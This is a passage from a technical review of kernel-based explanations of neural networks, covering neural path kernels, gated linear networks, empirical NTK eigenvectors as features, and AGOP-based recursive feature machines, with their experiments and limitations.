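If the gates carry most of the information a network uses from an image, the weight network might work without the image. In their 2022 follow-up, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the weight network a list of ones instead, while the gating network still received the image. This replaces the inner product of the inputs in the NPK with a constant and leaves the counts of shared units unchanged.

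They also shuffled the layers of gates, so that the first layer's gates might control the third layer of the weight network. The NPK of a fully connected network is a product over layers, so shuffling them does not change it. The theory therefore predicts that neither change will do much harm. On the usual picture of deep learning, both should, because each layer builds on the features of the one before.

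The prediction held up well. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues shuffled the gates between layers, trying all 23 possible reorderings in networks with four hidden layers and reversing the order within each block of layers in larger networks. An ordinary ResNet, a deep convolutional network with connections that skip some layers, scored 94.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. A weight network with the ResNet's trained gates scored 93.9 per cent with a constant input and 93.5 per cent with a constant input and shuffled gates. When the gates and weights trained together from scratch, the score was 93.3 per cent with the normal input and gate order, and 92.9 per cent with a constant input and shuffled gates.

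The follow-up concludes that looking for meaningful features in the weight network's hidden layers is pointless. The evidence is good for that network, but weaker as evidence against layer-by-layer learning in ordinary networks. The researchers chose each reordering before training the weights and kept it during testing, so the result does not mean that one could rearrange the layers of a finished network. The gating network also still processed the real image through its ReLU layers in the normal order. If it built complex features from simple ones, the reordering did not disrupt that process.

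The same paper derives the NPK for other architectures. In a convolutional network with pooling over the whole image, the kernel sums comparisons between one input and every shifted copy of the other, so shifting an image (with wrap-around at the edges) does not change its similarity to other images. In a ResNet with b skip connections, the kernel is a sum of 2ᵇ kernels, one for each set of blocks that a signal can skip. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an earlier finding by Veit and colleagues that removing a single layer reduced accuracy only slightly in trained ResNets but badly damaged a network without skip connections.

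### Removing the ReLUs from the gating network

The gating network in a deep gated network is as hard to interpret as any other ReLU network, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) remove its ReLUs in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*. In the resulting deep linearly gated network (DLGN), each gate, at any depth, is on if a weighted sum of the input numbers is positive. The weight network receives a constant input and combines the active paths.

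Lakshminarayanan and Singh call this model "mathematically interpretable" because it consists of two linear steps with a simple switch between them. The first step maps the input to the signals that control the gates, and the second maps the path features to the output.

The 2022 paper reports how much this reduces accuracy for a ResNet and for VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections. CIFAR-100 is a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. Max-pooling is a nonlinear step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, and the researchers consider it relatively harmless for interpretation.

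| | ordinary network | linear gating network | linear gating network with max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 61.5% | 69.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

These are strong results for a model with such simple gates. A purely linear version of VGG-16 scored only 37.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the switching and the weight network add a lot. The 2021 paper reports that the DLGN recovers more than 83.5 per cent of the ordinary network's performance. Error rates show the size of the loss more clearly than this ratio does. On CIFAR-100, the VGG-16 version misclassifies 38.5 per cent of the images, compared with 26.6 per cent for the ordinary network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge that the gap is large and that the role of the gating network's ReLUs still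 needs explaining.

Simpler models used to explain complicated ones often do not follow the original's computations. The gap also weakens the claim by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that the DLGN avoids this problem because it rearranges a ReLU network's computations. Beyond the first layer, a ReLU network's gates generally depend nonlinearly on the input, and rearranging the computations cannot make them linear. A DLGN must be trained separately and computes a different function. It may be a reasonable replacement for a ReLU network where some loss of accuracy is acceptable, but a description of its gates does not describe the network it replaces.

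### Half-spaces that one can draw

Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examine what the gates of a DLGN learn. They treat each path as a simple expert that makes predictions only for the inputs that activate it. Each gate in a DLGN is on for a half-space, which is all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. A path is active where the half-spaces of its units overlap, so its region is always a single piece with flat sides. In a ReLU network, the region can be much harder to describe. For example, Yadav and colleagues construct a path that is active for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 and between 2.5 and 3.5, but not in between.

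Their clearest experiment uses points on a circle, with a target that varies slowly along the top half and quickly along the bottom half. They trained a ReLU network and a DLGN, each with 16 units per layer, and counted the active paths that pairs of points shared. In both networks, many more paths became active for the top half than for the bottom. This pattern appeared by the third pass through the data, when the loss had only halved, and then changed little. Both networks fitted the data well after about 200 passes, while a DLGN with frozen random gates took more than 2,000.

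Because the inputs have only two dimensions, Yadav and colleagues could draw the half-space of every unit in the DLGN. Many units in the last layer had learned to switch on for roughly the top half of the circle. This makes part of what the network learned readable, and it suggests how the tangent kernel comes to suit the task. Gradient descent follows the current kernel and does not directly optimize it, but changing the weights shifts the regions where paths are active, which changes the kernel.

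A test on pictures of clothing gave a similar result. Yadav and colleagues kept the labels of five classes and made the other five harder by splitting each into clusters and giving the clusters random labels. More paths became active for the easy classes than for the hard ones. They regard this as a weakness of gradient descent, because the hard classes need more of the network's resources.

Yadav and colleagues hypothesise that ReLU networks learn in much the same way. The matching patterns on the circle support this, but a count of shared paths does not show where each path is active, and the ReLU network's regions may be far more complicated. A DLGN also becomes harder to interpret as the input dimension grows. On the circle, each boundary is a line that can be drawn, but for CIFAR-10 images it has 3,072 coefficients, and each prediction depends on how a great many such boundaries overlap.

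### From active paths to an explanation

In 2020, Lakshminarayanan and Singh wrote that their path view "makes the inner workings of deep neural networks interpretable", since the network encodes each input in the paths that input activates. The frozen-gate experiments are the best evidence that those paths matter. But they measure accuracy, and a set of gates can be enough for high accuracy without being intelligible to a person.

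The number of paths is one obstacle. One network in the paper classifies MNIST digits with five layers of weights and 128 units in each hidden layer. With 784 input pixels, it has 784 × 128⁴ paths, or about 2 × 10¹¹. If half of the units are on, about 17 million active paths start from each pixel. All the network's paths share about 150,000 weights, and a single weight between two hidden layers lies on almost 13 million of them. One can write the output as a sum over paths, but because they share weights, training cannot adjust one path without changing others, and removing one path would rarely mean anything.

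A defender could reply that nobody needs to list the paths, because computing the NPK requires only the inner product of the inputs and, for each layer, the number of units active for both inputs. These counts can show where the network begins to treat two images differently. For example, the images might share most of their active units in every hidden layer except the last, where they share few. The counts do not show what those units respond to or why the difference matters for the answer.

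*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce the paths to a number a person could examine. For a single input, it uses gradients to pick a limited number of hidden units per layer that favour the predicted class, then calculates the linear model that runs through them. The user chooses how many layers and units to include, and different settings produce different paths. The method can explain part of one prediction, but it does not give a single description of the network for all inputs.

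Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, look for a description that covers a whole task. They match a ReLU network with a gated linear network that produces the same outputs throughout training, and look for the smallest number of distinct gate patterns that can do this. Copying every gate always gives a match, but they call that solution "not desirable" because it reveals nothing about the network's structure.

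In one of their tasks, two inputs form an exclusive-or problem (two-bit parity), and a third input separates the classes by an adjustable gap. They compared a ReLU network of 128 hidden units with two simple gated networks. One had two pathways and used the third input, while the other had four pathways, each active for a single example. The ReLU network's loss closely followed that of whichever gated network learned faster. As the gap narrowed, the ReLU network switched to the four-pathway solution well before the problem required it. Here the gates explain something about the mechanism, since they show which of the two solutions the network learned and predict when it would switch.

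In a larger task, a ReLU network had to give the properties of objects in three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues found that it behaved like four modules, three of which were each active in two of the contexts. Each of these three also produced some wrong answers, which the others cancelled. Someone who studied one module alone would therefore misread its role, even though the overall arrangement is simple. The researchers found these patterns in small tasks whose structure they had designed, and their exact solutions depend on assumptions about that structure. A handful of gate patterns may not be enough for photographs or text.

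The path description is also limited to certain types of network. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends it to almost any arrangement of layers, including skip connections and max-pooling, but the units must still be ReLUs, linear units or pooling units. Many language models use smooth activation functions, whose gates are rarely fully on or off, so there is no clear set of active paths to count. They also use attention, which mixes information from different positions in the text with weights that depend on the text, so a path's value varies with the input. Neither the separation of gates from weights nor the NPK theorem carries over to these models without further work.

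## The view that the trained network's kernel reveals its features

The path kernel requires a record of the whole training run, and the neural path kernel applies mainly to ReLU networks. A simpler proposal uses only the finished network and treats its empirical NTK (eNTK) as a description of what the network has learned.

When the tangent kernel is constant and the network's initial output is zero, training produces the kernel regression predictor, f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. The view that the trained network's kernel reveals its features rests on the conjecture that the same formula, with the kernel from the end of training, also approximates networks whose kernels have changed. Lin (2026), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calls this the empirical NTK hypothesis and notes that it has held in some experiments, but that nobody knows in general when it is true.

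As noted earlier, a trained network's output is always a weighted sum of its final tangent features. Regression on the training examples may or may not recover the network's function, since other functions fit those examples too. Even if it did, the formula could not replace training, because the kernel can be computed only after training. But the objection that a fixed kernel leaves out learned features would no longer apply, because this kernel can include features learned during training.

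### How a kernel turns towards its task

The two-input network f(x) = b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) shows how a changing kernel can still lead to kernel regression. As before, the training examples are (1, 0) with target 4 and (0, 1) with target 0, but now all the weights start at a hundredth of their earlier size, with b = 0.01 and w = (0.006, 0.008). While the output is close to zero, w₁ grows at rate 4b and b grows at rate 4w₁. Each speeds up the other, so both grow exponentially, but w₂ barely moves.

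| | kernel value of (1, 0) with itself | kernel value of (0, 1) with itself | ratio | loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.8 | 100% |
| output at 1% of target | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 98% |
| end | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0% |

The kernel aligns with the relevant input before the loss falls noticeably, then grows a hundredfold in scale without changing shape. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

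In the second phase, the kernel is g(t)K, where K is the final kernel and g(t) is a number that grows during training. The errors follow de/dt = −g(t)Ke. g(t) changes how fast the errors shrink but not the path they take, so the result is the same as training with the final kernel from the start. Atanasov and colleagues prove that a network with these two phases ends at the solution of kernel regression with its final kernel, apart from a difference that vanishes as the starting weights shrink.

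They then derive the two phases for linear networks, which have no activation function. With two layers, alignment takes time proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the target. The loss starts to fall only after about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the starting weights, so making σ smaller delays the fall in the loss without delaying alignment. With three or more layers, smaller starting weights delay both equally, but in simulations alignment still came first. The final kernel of a linear network with L layers gives the task's direction L times the weight of any other direction, which is why the ratio in the table ends at 2.

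Besides small starting weights, silent alignment requires data that vary about equally in every direction. Researchers can arrange this by rescaling the data, a step called whitening. Suppose instead that a target depends equally on two inputs, but the first has nine times the variance of the second. The kernel initially turns towards (9, 1), because the first input produces most of the early gradient. It later has to turn to (1, 1) while the loss is falling, so the second phase is no longer a simple change of scale.

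The linear derivation is limited evidence for the conjecture. Atanasov and colleagues show that in linear networks, regression with the kernel from any moment of training gives the same final function, so the final kernel has no advantage over earlier ones. Their experiments with nonlinear networks are a better test. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel had aligned with the labels by time 50, well before the loss began to change at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not. The outputs of a deep convolutional network trained on 100 whitened photographs correlated strongly with those of regression with its final kernel.

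The match was worse on photographs without whitening. The alignment kept changing as the loss fell, and the network's function differed from regression with the final kernel, though that kernel still did much better than the initial one. Photographs normally vary far more in some directions than in others, so they usually don't meet the conditions for silent alignment.

Kernels also align with the task during ordinary training. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, trained a six-layer network to tell whether a point in a square lay inside a central disc. During training, the disc's boundary appeared in the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. The twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent of the largest, so the kernel had stretched along a few directions related to the classes.

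They found the same on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, a deep convolutional network. They measured the stretching by the kernel's effective rank, which indicates how many eigenvalues matter. The effective rank of ten eigenvalues is 10 if they are all equal, but about 1.6 if one makes up 91 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each. Early in training, the effective rank of the network's kernel fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. The largest 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues then made up more than 70 per cent of the total.

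Baratin and colleagues also measured how closely the kernel's similarities matched the class labels. The match improved throughout training and was stronger in deeper networks. When they mixed 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits with 1,000 randomly labelled ones, the kernel aligned faster and more closely with the labels of the ordinary digits than with the random ones. A kernel that favours the pattern most examples share makes that pattern even easier to learn, and Baratin and colleagues argue that this helps large networks to generalise. Their measurements give a reason to look at the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel, but they do not establish the conjecture, which also requires the kernel to stop turning before most of the learning happens.

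### From an eigenvector to a candidate feature

Kernel regression splits into one term for each eigenvector:

f(x) = Σ_i (v_i · y)(k(x) · v_i)/λ_i,

where v_i is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_i is its eigenvalue. Each term is a function of the input, so one can ask what it responds to.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this split to study adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. They calculated the terms for infinite-width kernels that distinguish cars from aeroplanes, and visualised the pixels each term was most sensitive to. The fourth term seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The leading terms tended to be robust to small alterations to the image. Many later terms helped to predict the class but were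 easily disrupted by such alterations and looked random to people.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the eNTK of finite networks trained on adversarial examples. The kernel rotated further and stabilized sooner than in ordinary training, and its largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of the total. Lin names one other close predecessor, Loo and colleagues, who visualized kernel eigenvectors for small image networks in 2022.

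Tsilivis and Kempe visualized terms from kernels fixed before training, so no network had learned them. Evidently, an eigenvector can look meaningful because of the data and architecture alone. To treat an eigenvector of a trained network's kernel as evidence of learning, researchers need to compare it with the eigenvectors of the same network's kernel before training.

In a paper first released in October 2025, Lin applies the idea to mechanistic interpretability. She hypothesizes that the leading eigenvectors of the eNTK at the end of training match the features the network uses. An eigenvector and a feature such as "contains a past-tense verb" each assign a number to every input in a dataset. If the feature is known, one can test the match by measuring how closely the two lists of numbers agree.

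She expects a match because a few eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest. If regression with the eNTK approximates the network, she argues, then regression with only the leading eigenvectors should be a good approximation too, and those eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

This argument also assumes that the targets lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, which the eigenvalues alone cannot establish. In the earlier example of the cat, dog and car, the targets (3, 0, 2) are the sum of 1.5 × (1, 1, 0), 1.5 × (1, −1, 0) and 2 × (0, 0, 1). The first pattern has eigenvalue 3 and the second has eigenvalue 1, but they contribute equally to the fitted outputs. Dropping the second would give the cat and the dog the same prediction, 1.5. Alignment during training makes the assumption more likely to hold but does not guarantee it.

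### Computing the eigenvectors of a large network

A network with several outputs has a tangent kernel value for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs. With N inputs and C outputs, that is N × N × C × C numbers, but an eigenvector calculation needs a square matrix. Lin either takes one output at a time, which gives an N × N matrix, or treats each combination of an input and an output as a separate item, which gives an NC × NC matrix.

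The tangent kernel is a sum over all of the network's parameters, so restricting the sum to one layer's parameters gives a kernel for that layer. Lin uses these layer kernels to find where in a network a feature appears. Kernels of different layers can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so examining them separately also keeps the largest from obscuring the others.

Calculating the matrix directly takes a lot of computation in a large model. For a model with 270 million parameters, the gradients of a single output on 1,024 inputs contain more than 270 billion numbers. For the language model, Lin therefore uses Lanczos iteration, a standard method that finds a matrix's leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by that matrix.

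For example, multiplying (1, 0, 0) by the matrix K for the three objects gives (2, 1, 0). Subtracting the first vector from the second gives (1, 1, 0), which is the leading eigenvector. Lanczos iteration multiplies by the matrix many times and looks for the best approximate eigenvectors among all linear combinations of the starting vector and the results.

A tangent kernel K can be multiplied by a vector v without constructing the full matrix. One backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs weighted by the entries of v. The entries of Kv are the rates at which the outputs would change if the parameters moved along that gradient.

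An eigenvector v has values only for the inputs in the dataset. The usual way to extend it to a new input x is to multiply each of those values by x's similarity to the corresponding input, add the results, and divide by the eigenvalue λ. This score, (k(x) · v)/λ, equals the eigenvector's own value for any input in the dataset. The eigenvector (1, 1, 0) separates the two animals from the car. The furry toy on wheels has a similarity of 1 to each of the three objects, so its score is (1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, compared with 1 for the cat and 0 for the car. Because any input can be scored, a researcher can search for the inputs that score highest and try to say what they have in common.

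### A test with known features

Lin's method is easiest to check on a network whose features are known in advance. In a February 2026 version of the paper, she used a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. The network receives 50 numbers, each of which is a feature, passes them through a narrower hidden layer and is trained to reproduce them. If most features are usually zero, the network can store more of them than it has hidden units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition.

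Lin trained such networks on 500 inputs, with 10 or 40 hidden units, and calculated the eigenvalues of the eNTK over all input-output pairs. In every case, the eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, once between the features the network could reproduce and those it could not, and once after the fiftieth eigenvalue. After an adjustment, the 50 leading eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one, whether or not the network used superposition.

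The result depends on how the gradients are adjusted. The network's loss counts some features more than others, and Lin rescaled the gradients by a power of each feature's importance. With the power that corresponds to the loss, the leading eigenvectors matched only the important features. They matched all 50 with a weaker rescaling, but one would need to know the features already to recognise that setting as the right one. The set-up may also have helped, because each feature has its own output and the matrix has separate rows for each output.

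The leading 50 eigenvectors also included features that the network failed to reproduce, so a feature can appear among the leading eigenvectors without the network representing it well enough to use. In this experiment, the first drop in the eigenvalues separated the features the network reproduced from those it did not, but someone studying an unfamiliar network would have to know which drop to use.

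The current version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, presented at ICML 2026, omits the superposition experiment. It keeps the experiments on two networks trained on modular addition, where the leading eigenvectors matched the wave-like features the networks were known to use, and adds one on a pretrained language model.

### Grammar in a small language model

The language model is Gemma-3-270M, a small open model from Google. Lin gave it 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage stops just before a word that the model has to predict. Lin labelled these words for 14 grammatical features. Eight were parts of speech, such as noun or conjunction, and six were finer properties, such as past tense or plural number. A language-analysis program assigned the finer labels, and a fixed rule removed those that were rare or redundant.

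For each layer, Lin calculated 25 leading eigenvectors of the eNTK and, as a baseline, 25 principal components of the layer's activations. For each feature, she compared the best eNTK eigenvector with the best principal component. She scored each by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen passage with the feature above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

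The eNTK did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 features. The exception was the third person (words such as "he" and "they"). Lin repeated the experiment on three new samples of passages, and the eNTK did better on 14 of 14 features, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 (one feature was too rare in the last sample). In the first repeat, it scored 0.98 against 0.89 for infinitive verbs and 0.97 against 0.93 for nouns, but its lead for conjunctions was negligible, at 0.841 to 0.835. The eNTK did better on the third person in two of the three repeats, so its original loss there probably does not reflect a lasting weakness.

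A person can interpret some directions without labels. For one direction in layer 16, the 20 highest-scoring passages all come just before a verb in its basic form, with endings such as "started to", "wanted to" and "didn't". For one in layer 15, all but one of the top 20 come before a common noun, and the exception comes before "Girl" in the name "Little Girl". Lin chose these as especially clear examples, so they do not show how many of the 25 directions per layer a person could name.

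Principal components are an informative baseline because they use one of the two factors in the eNTK. Lin shows that the kernel of a weight matrix in a transformer is built from two factors. The first, which principal components also use, is the inner product of the activations entering the matrix for the two inputs. The second measures how similarly the model's outputs respond to changes in the activations leaving the matrix. If two passages have very similar activations in a layer but the rest of the model uses them in unrelated ways, the second factor is near zero and so is the kernel.

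The experiment therefore suggests that information about the later layers helps to identify grammatical features, but it does not show that the eNTK is the best way to use that information. Principal components are also a modest baseline, since interpretability researchers more often use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features.

The choice of features probably also favoured the eNTK. All 14 describe the next word, which the model's outputs predict, and the eNTK is built from the gradients of those outputs. Principal components have no such link to the next word. A fairer comparison would need features of the passage itself, such as which character is speaking or whether the story has turned sad.

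### Correlation and intervention

Lin describes her evidence as "correlational, not causal". An eNTK direction that scores highly before past-tense verbs correlates with the past tense, but she has not shown, by changing the model along that direction, that its use of the past tense changes too. Without such an intervention, she cannot rule out that the model represents tense in some other way that happens to correlate with the eigenvector.

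Every eigenvector corresponds to a direction in parameter space, which suggests one intervention. A small step in that direction changes the outputs on the dataset in proportion to the eigenvector's entries. For the three objects, the eigenvector (1, 1, 0) corresponds to raising the weight for fur by 2 and the weights for purring and barking by 1 each. This raises the outputs for the cat and the dog by 3 each and leaves the car's unchanged.

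But that would happen for any eigenvector of any tangent kernel, even an untrained network's. The result shows that the network could easily learn to treat animals differently from cars, but not whether it already does. A convincing test would be to disable whatever the eigenvector is supposed to reveal and check that the related behaviour disappears while other behaviour stays intact.

### Discarding the small eigenvalues

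Some researchers hope to build safety guarantees on the leading eigenvectors. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Lin co-wrote, borrows from renormalisation. Physicists use this set of methods to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. They can predict a magnet's behaviour without following every atom, because most of the atomic detail has no effect at larger scales.

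One of their suggestions is to use a kernel's eigenvalues as the scale. A researcher would choose a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error, keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed some cutoff, and discard the rest as noise. The aim is to guarantee that no change confined to the discarded part could alter the behaviour by more than that error. If the guarantee held for deception, for example, an auditor could examine a limited number of features and know that the rest contained nothing important.

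Greenspan and colleagues do not yet have a guarantee of this kind for any realistic model. They list ways the approach could fail. For example, a component could be what physicists call "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that it looks negligible but has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. They also leave open how kernel features relate to those that sparse autoencoders find.

In their work on adversarial examples, Tsilivis and Kempe found that standard models rely both on robust features, which mostly have large eigenvalues, and on fragile features, which have smaller ones. When they kept only the robust features, the resulting classifiers were not both usefully accurate and robust. The features with small eigenvalues therefore carried information that the models needed but an attacker could exploit. A guarantee about worst-case behaviour would have to cover those features, so ranking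 features by eigenvalue is unlikely to be enough on its own to provide one.

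## The view that kernel machines can learn features themselves

The eNTK of a trained network can contain learned features only because a network has already learned them. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that a kernel machine can learn features without a network. In their view, networks learn features by a single statistical operation, which gives more weight to the input directions that affect the output most, and a kernel machine can perform the same operation.

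### Which directions change the output

The operation uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For a model f, the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Multiplying every entry of this list by every other gives a square table, and AGOP is the average of these tables over the data:

AGOP = (1/N) Σ_n ∇ₓf(x_n) ∇ₓf(x_n)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry measures how strongly the output depends on one input variable. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which small changes to the inputs affect the output most. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) points out that statisticians had long used this matrix to find the relevant variables in a dataset.

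The eNTK is also built from gradients, but with respect to the parameters, and it has one entry for each pair of inputs, whereas AGOP has one for each pair of input coordinates. The two-input network f(x) = b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) ended training at b = 2 and w = (2, 0), so its input gradient is (4, 0) everywhere. Its AGOP has 16 in the entry for the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, which correctly shows that the second coordinate is irrelevant. The lazy version, with b near 100 and w near (0.04, 0), has the same AGOP but a very different tangent kernel. The AGOP of a whole network depends only on the function and the data, not on how the network computes that function.

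### Do the weights match AGOP?

For a layer with weight matrix W, the product WᵀW shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. Radhakrishnan and colleagues claim that in a trained network this product is proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. Later work allows it to be proportional to a power of the AGOP instead. In the example, WᵀW has an entry of 4 where the AGOP has 16, so the power is ½.

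They tested the claim on ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces by features such as a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. To limit the influence of the random initialization in the tabular experiments, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before comparing.

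Some agreement between AGOP and WᵀW is automatic. By the chain rule, AGOP = WᵀQW, where Q is the same kind of average, but with gradients taken with respect to the layer's output. If the later layers are equally sensitive in every direction, Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, and AGOP is proportional to WᵀW even if W is untrained. One of the theorems offered in support of the claim is an example of this, since it holds for any fixed first layer, provided that the later layers are random and infinitely wide. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that AGOP describes a layer's weights than that it explains how training produced them.

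Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) give a fuller proof for linear networks in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. They show that with L layers and matched starting weights, the first layer satisfies WᵀW = AGOP^(1/L) throughout gradient flow. The layers stay matched during training, so each contributes one factor of WᵀW to AGOP. If the starting weights are not matched, a penalty on large weights brings the network to the same relation over time.

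The relation can fail for nonlinear networks, even ones that fit perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider a target that adds the positive parts of two inputs, which two ReLU units can compute exactly, one for each input. With inputs spread evenly around zero, the matrices are

WᵀW = [1 0; 0 1] and AGOP = ¼ [2 1; 1 2],

where a semicolon starts a new row. No power of the second is proportional to the first. Yet the Pearson correlation between their entries is exactly 1, because they differ only by a scale and a constant. A high correlation can therefore hide a failure of the claim.

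*The Features at Convergence Theorem*, by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), gives a stronger counterexample. Mikhail Belkin co-wrote both this paper and the original. The target function is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only the first two coordinates affect the output, so they dominate AGOP. But the network has to learn the much larger second term from rare examples, so most of its weight goes to the last two coordinates. The cosine similarity between AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

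Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose another formula. When training with a penalty of strength λ has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

WᵀW = −(1/Nλ) Σ_n g_n h_nᵀ,

where h_n is the layer's input on example n and g_n is the gradient of the loss with respect to h_n. In the counterexample this formula reached a similarity of 0.994. It is provable where the AGOP claim is a conjecture, but it applies only at the end of training. In photograph classifiers, its correlation with the weights was low for most of training.

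Later results suggest that AGOP and the weights often share directions but differ in the relative size of each. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports ReLU networks in which 83 to 90 per cent of AGOP's total lay in the relevant directions, compared with 29 to 50 per cent for the weights. This rules out simple proportionality between the two, though the experiment did not test proportionality to a power of AGOP. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, examines the weaker condition that the two matrices share eigenvectors, and concludes that whether it holds depends on the layer and that training does not always produce it.

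### A kernel machine that reweights its inputs

Whether or not networks follow the rule exactly, AGOP can be calculated for any differentiable model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use it in an algorithm they call the recursive feature machine (RFM). Its kernel measures the distance between inputs x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

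1. Fit a kernel regression to the training data, using the current M.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function at the training inputs.
3. Replace M with this AGOP, or a power of it.

Suppose the training inputs are the four corners (±1, ±1) and the target is x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. This example uses the Gaussian kernel k(x, z) = 2^(−D/4), where D is the squared distance under M, because it makes the arithmetic easier than the original paper's kernel does. At the start, neighbouring corners have similarity ½ and opposite corners have similarity ¼. Kernel regression fits all four targets exactly, with weights of 4/3 on the two corners where x₁ = 1 and −4/3 on the other two.

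The fitted function still depends on x₂, because its output shrinks with distance from the training points in every direction. At (1, 3), where the correct answer is 1, it gives 0.375. At each corner, its slope is 0.69 along x₁ and either 0.23 or −0.23 along x₂. The products of the two slopes cancel across the corners, so the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP are zero. Its diagonal entries are 0.48 for x₁ and 0.053 for x₂, a ratio of 9 to 1.

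Rescaling AGOP so that its largest entry is 1 gives an M that counts squared differences in x₂ only a ninth as much as those in x₁. With this M, the refitted machine predicts 0.86 at (1, 3). In the next AGOP, the entry for x₁ is about 350 times the entry for x₂, and a third fit predicts 0.996 at the same point. The machine has learned from the labels to give x₂ almost no weight, although it has no hidden units.

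On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel without reweighting, 82.7 per cent for the infinite-width NTK and 79.4 per cent for a neural network. Boix-Adsera and colleagues reran the comparison and obtained almost the same gain over the fixed kernel. They also replaced AGOP with their own formula, which scored 85.2 per cent against 85.1 for AGOP, so these results do not show that the gain depends on AGOP specifically.

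The RFM's features also resemble a trained network's. In 12 face-classification tasks, the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix correlated above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first-layer WᵀW. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an RFM could approximate a trained network's eNTK without training the network.

The lower bound for sparse parities also doesn't apply to RFMs, because their kernel is not fixed. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained an RFM on 5,000 examples of a parity of 3 bits out of 50. There are 19,600 such parities, so a fixed kernel with 5,000 examples can capture on average at most about a quarter of the target. The RFM learned the task, and its matrix picked out the three relevant bits. RFMs have learned modular addition too.

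*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why an inaccurate first fit can still be useful. Its proof covers polynomial targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. If the target's linear and quadratic parts involve all of these directions, the AGOP of a single fit can identify them before the fit predicts accurately. With 100 input variables, this takes somewhat more than ten thousand examples, while an ordinary kernel needs about a million to learn a cubic target. The proof assumes that each relevant direction is spread over many input variables. It does not explain the success on parities, which have no simpler part to learn first.

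### Finding concepts in language models

The same group has since used RFMs to look for concepts inside language models. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with prompts labelled for a concept, such as hallucination (a false statement presented as fact). They record the activations at the last position of each prompt and train one RFM per layer to predict the label. The leading eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP are the "concept vectors". A final predictor combines the components of the activations along these vectors across all layers.

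The usual alternative is a linear probe, a linear or logistic regression fitted to the activations. The table shows accuracy on four hallucination tests with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each row gives the best result among all versions of the method, whether they use one layer or all of them.

| | HaluEval | HaluEval, transferred | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best method using an RFM | 93.8% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
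| best purely linear or logistic method | 93.5% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

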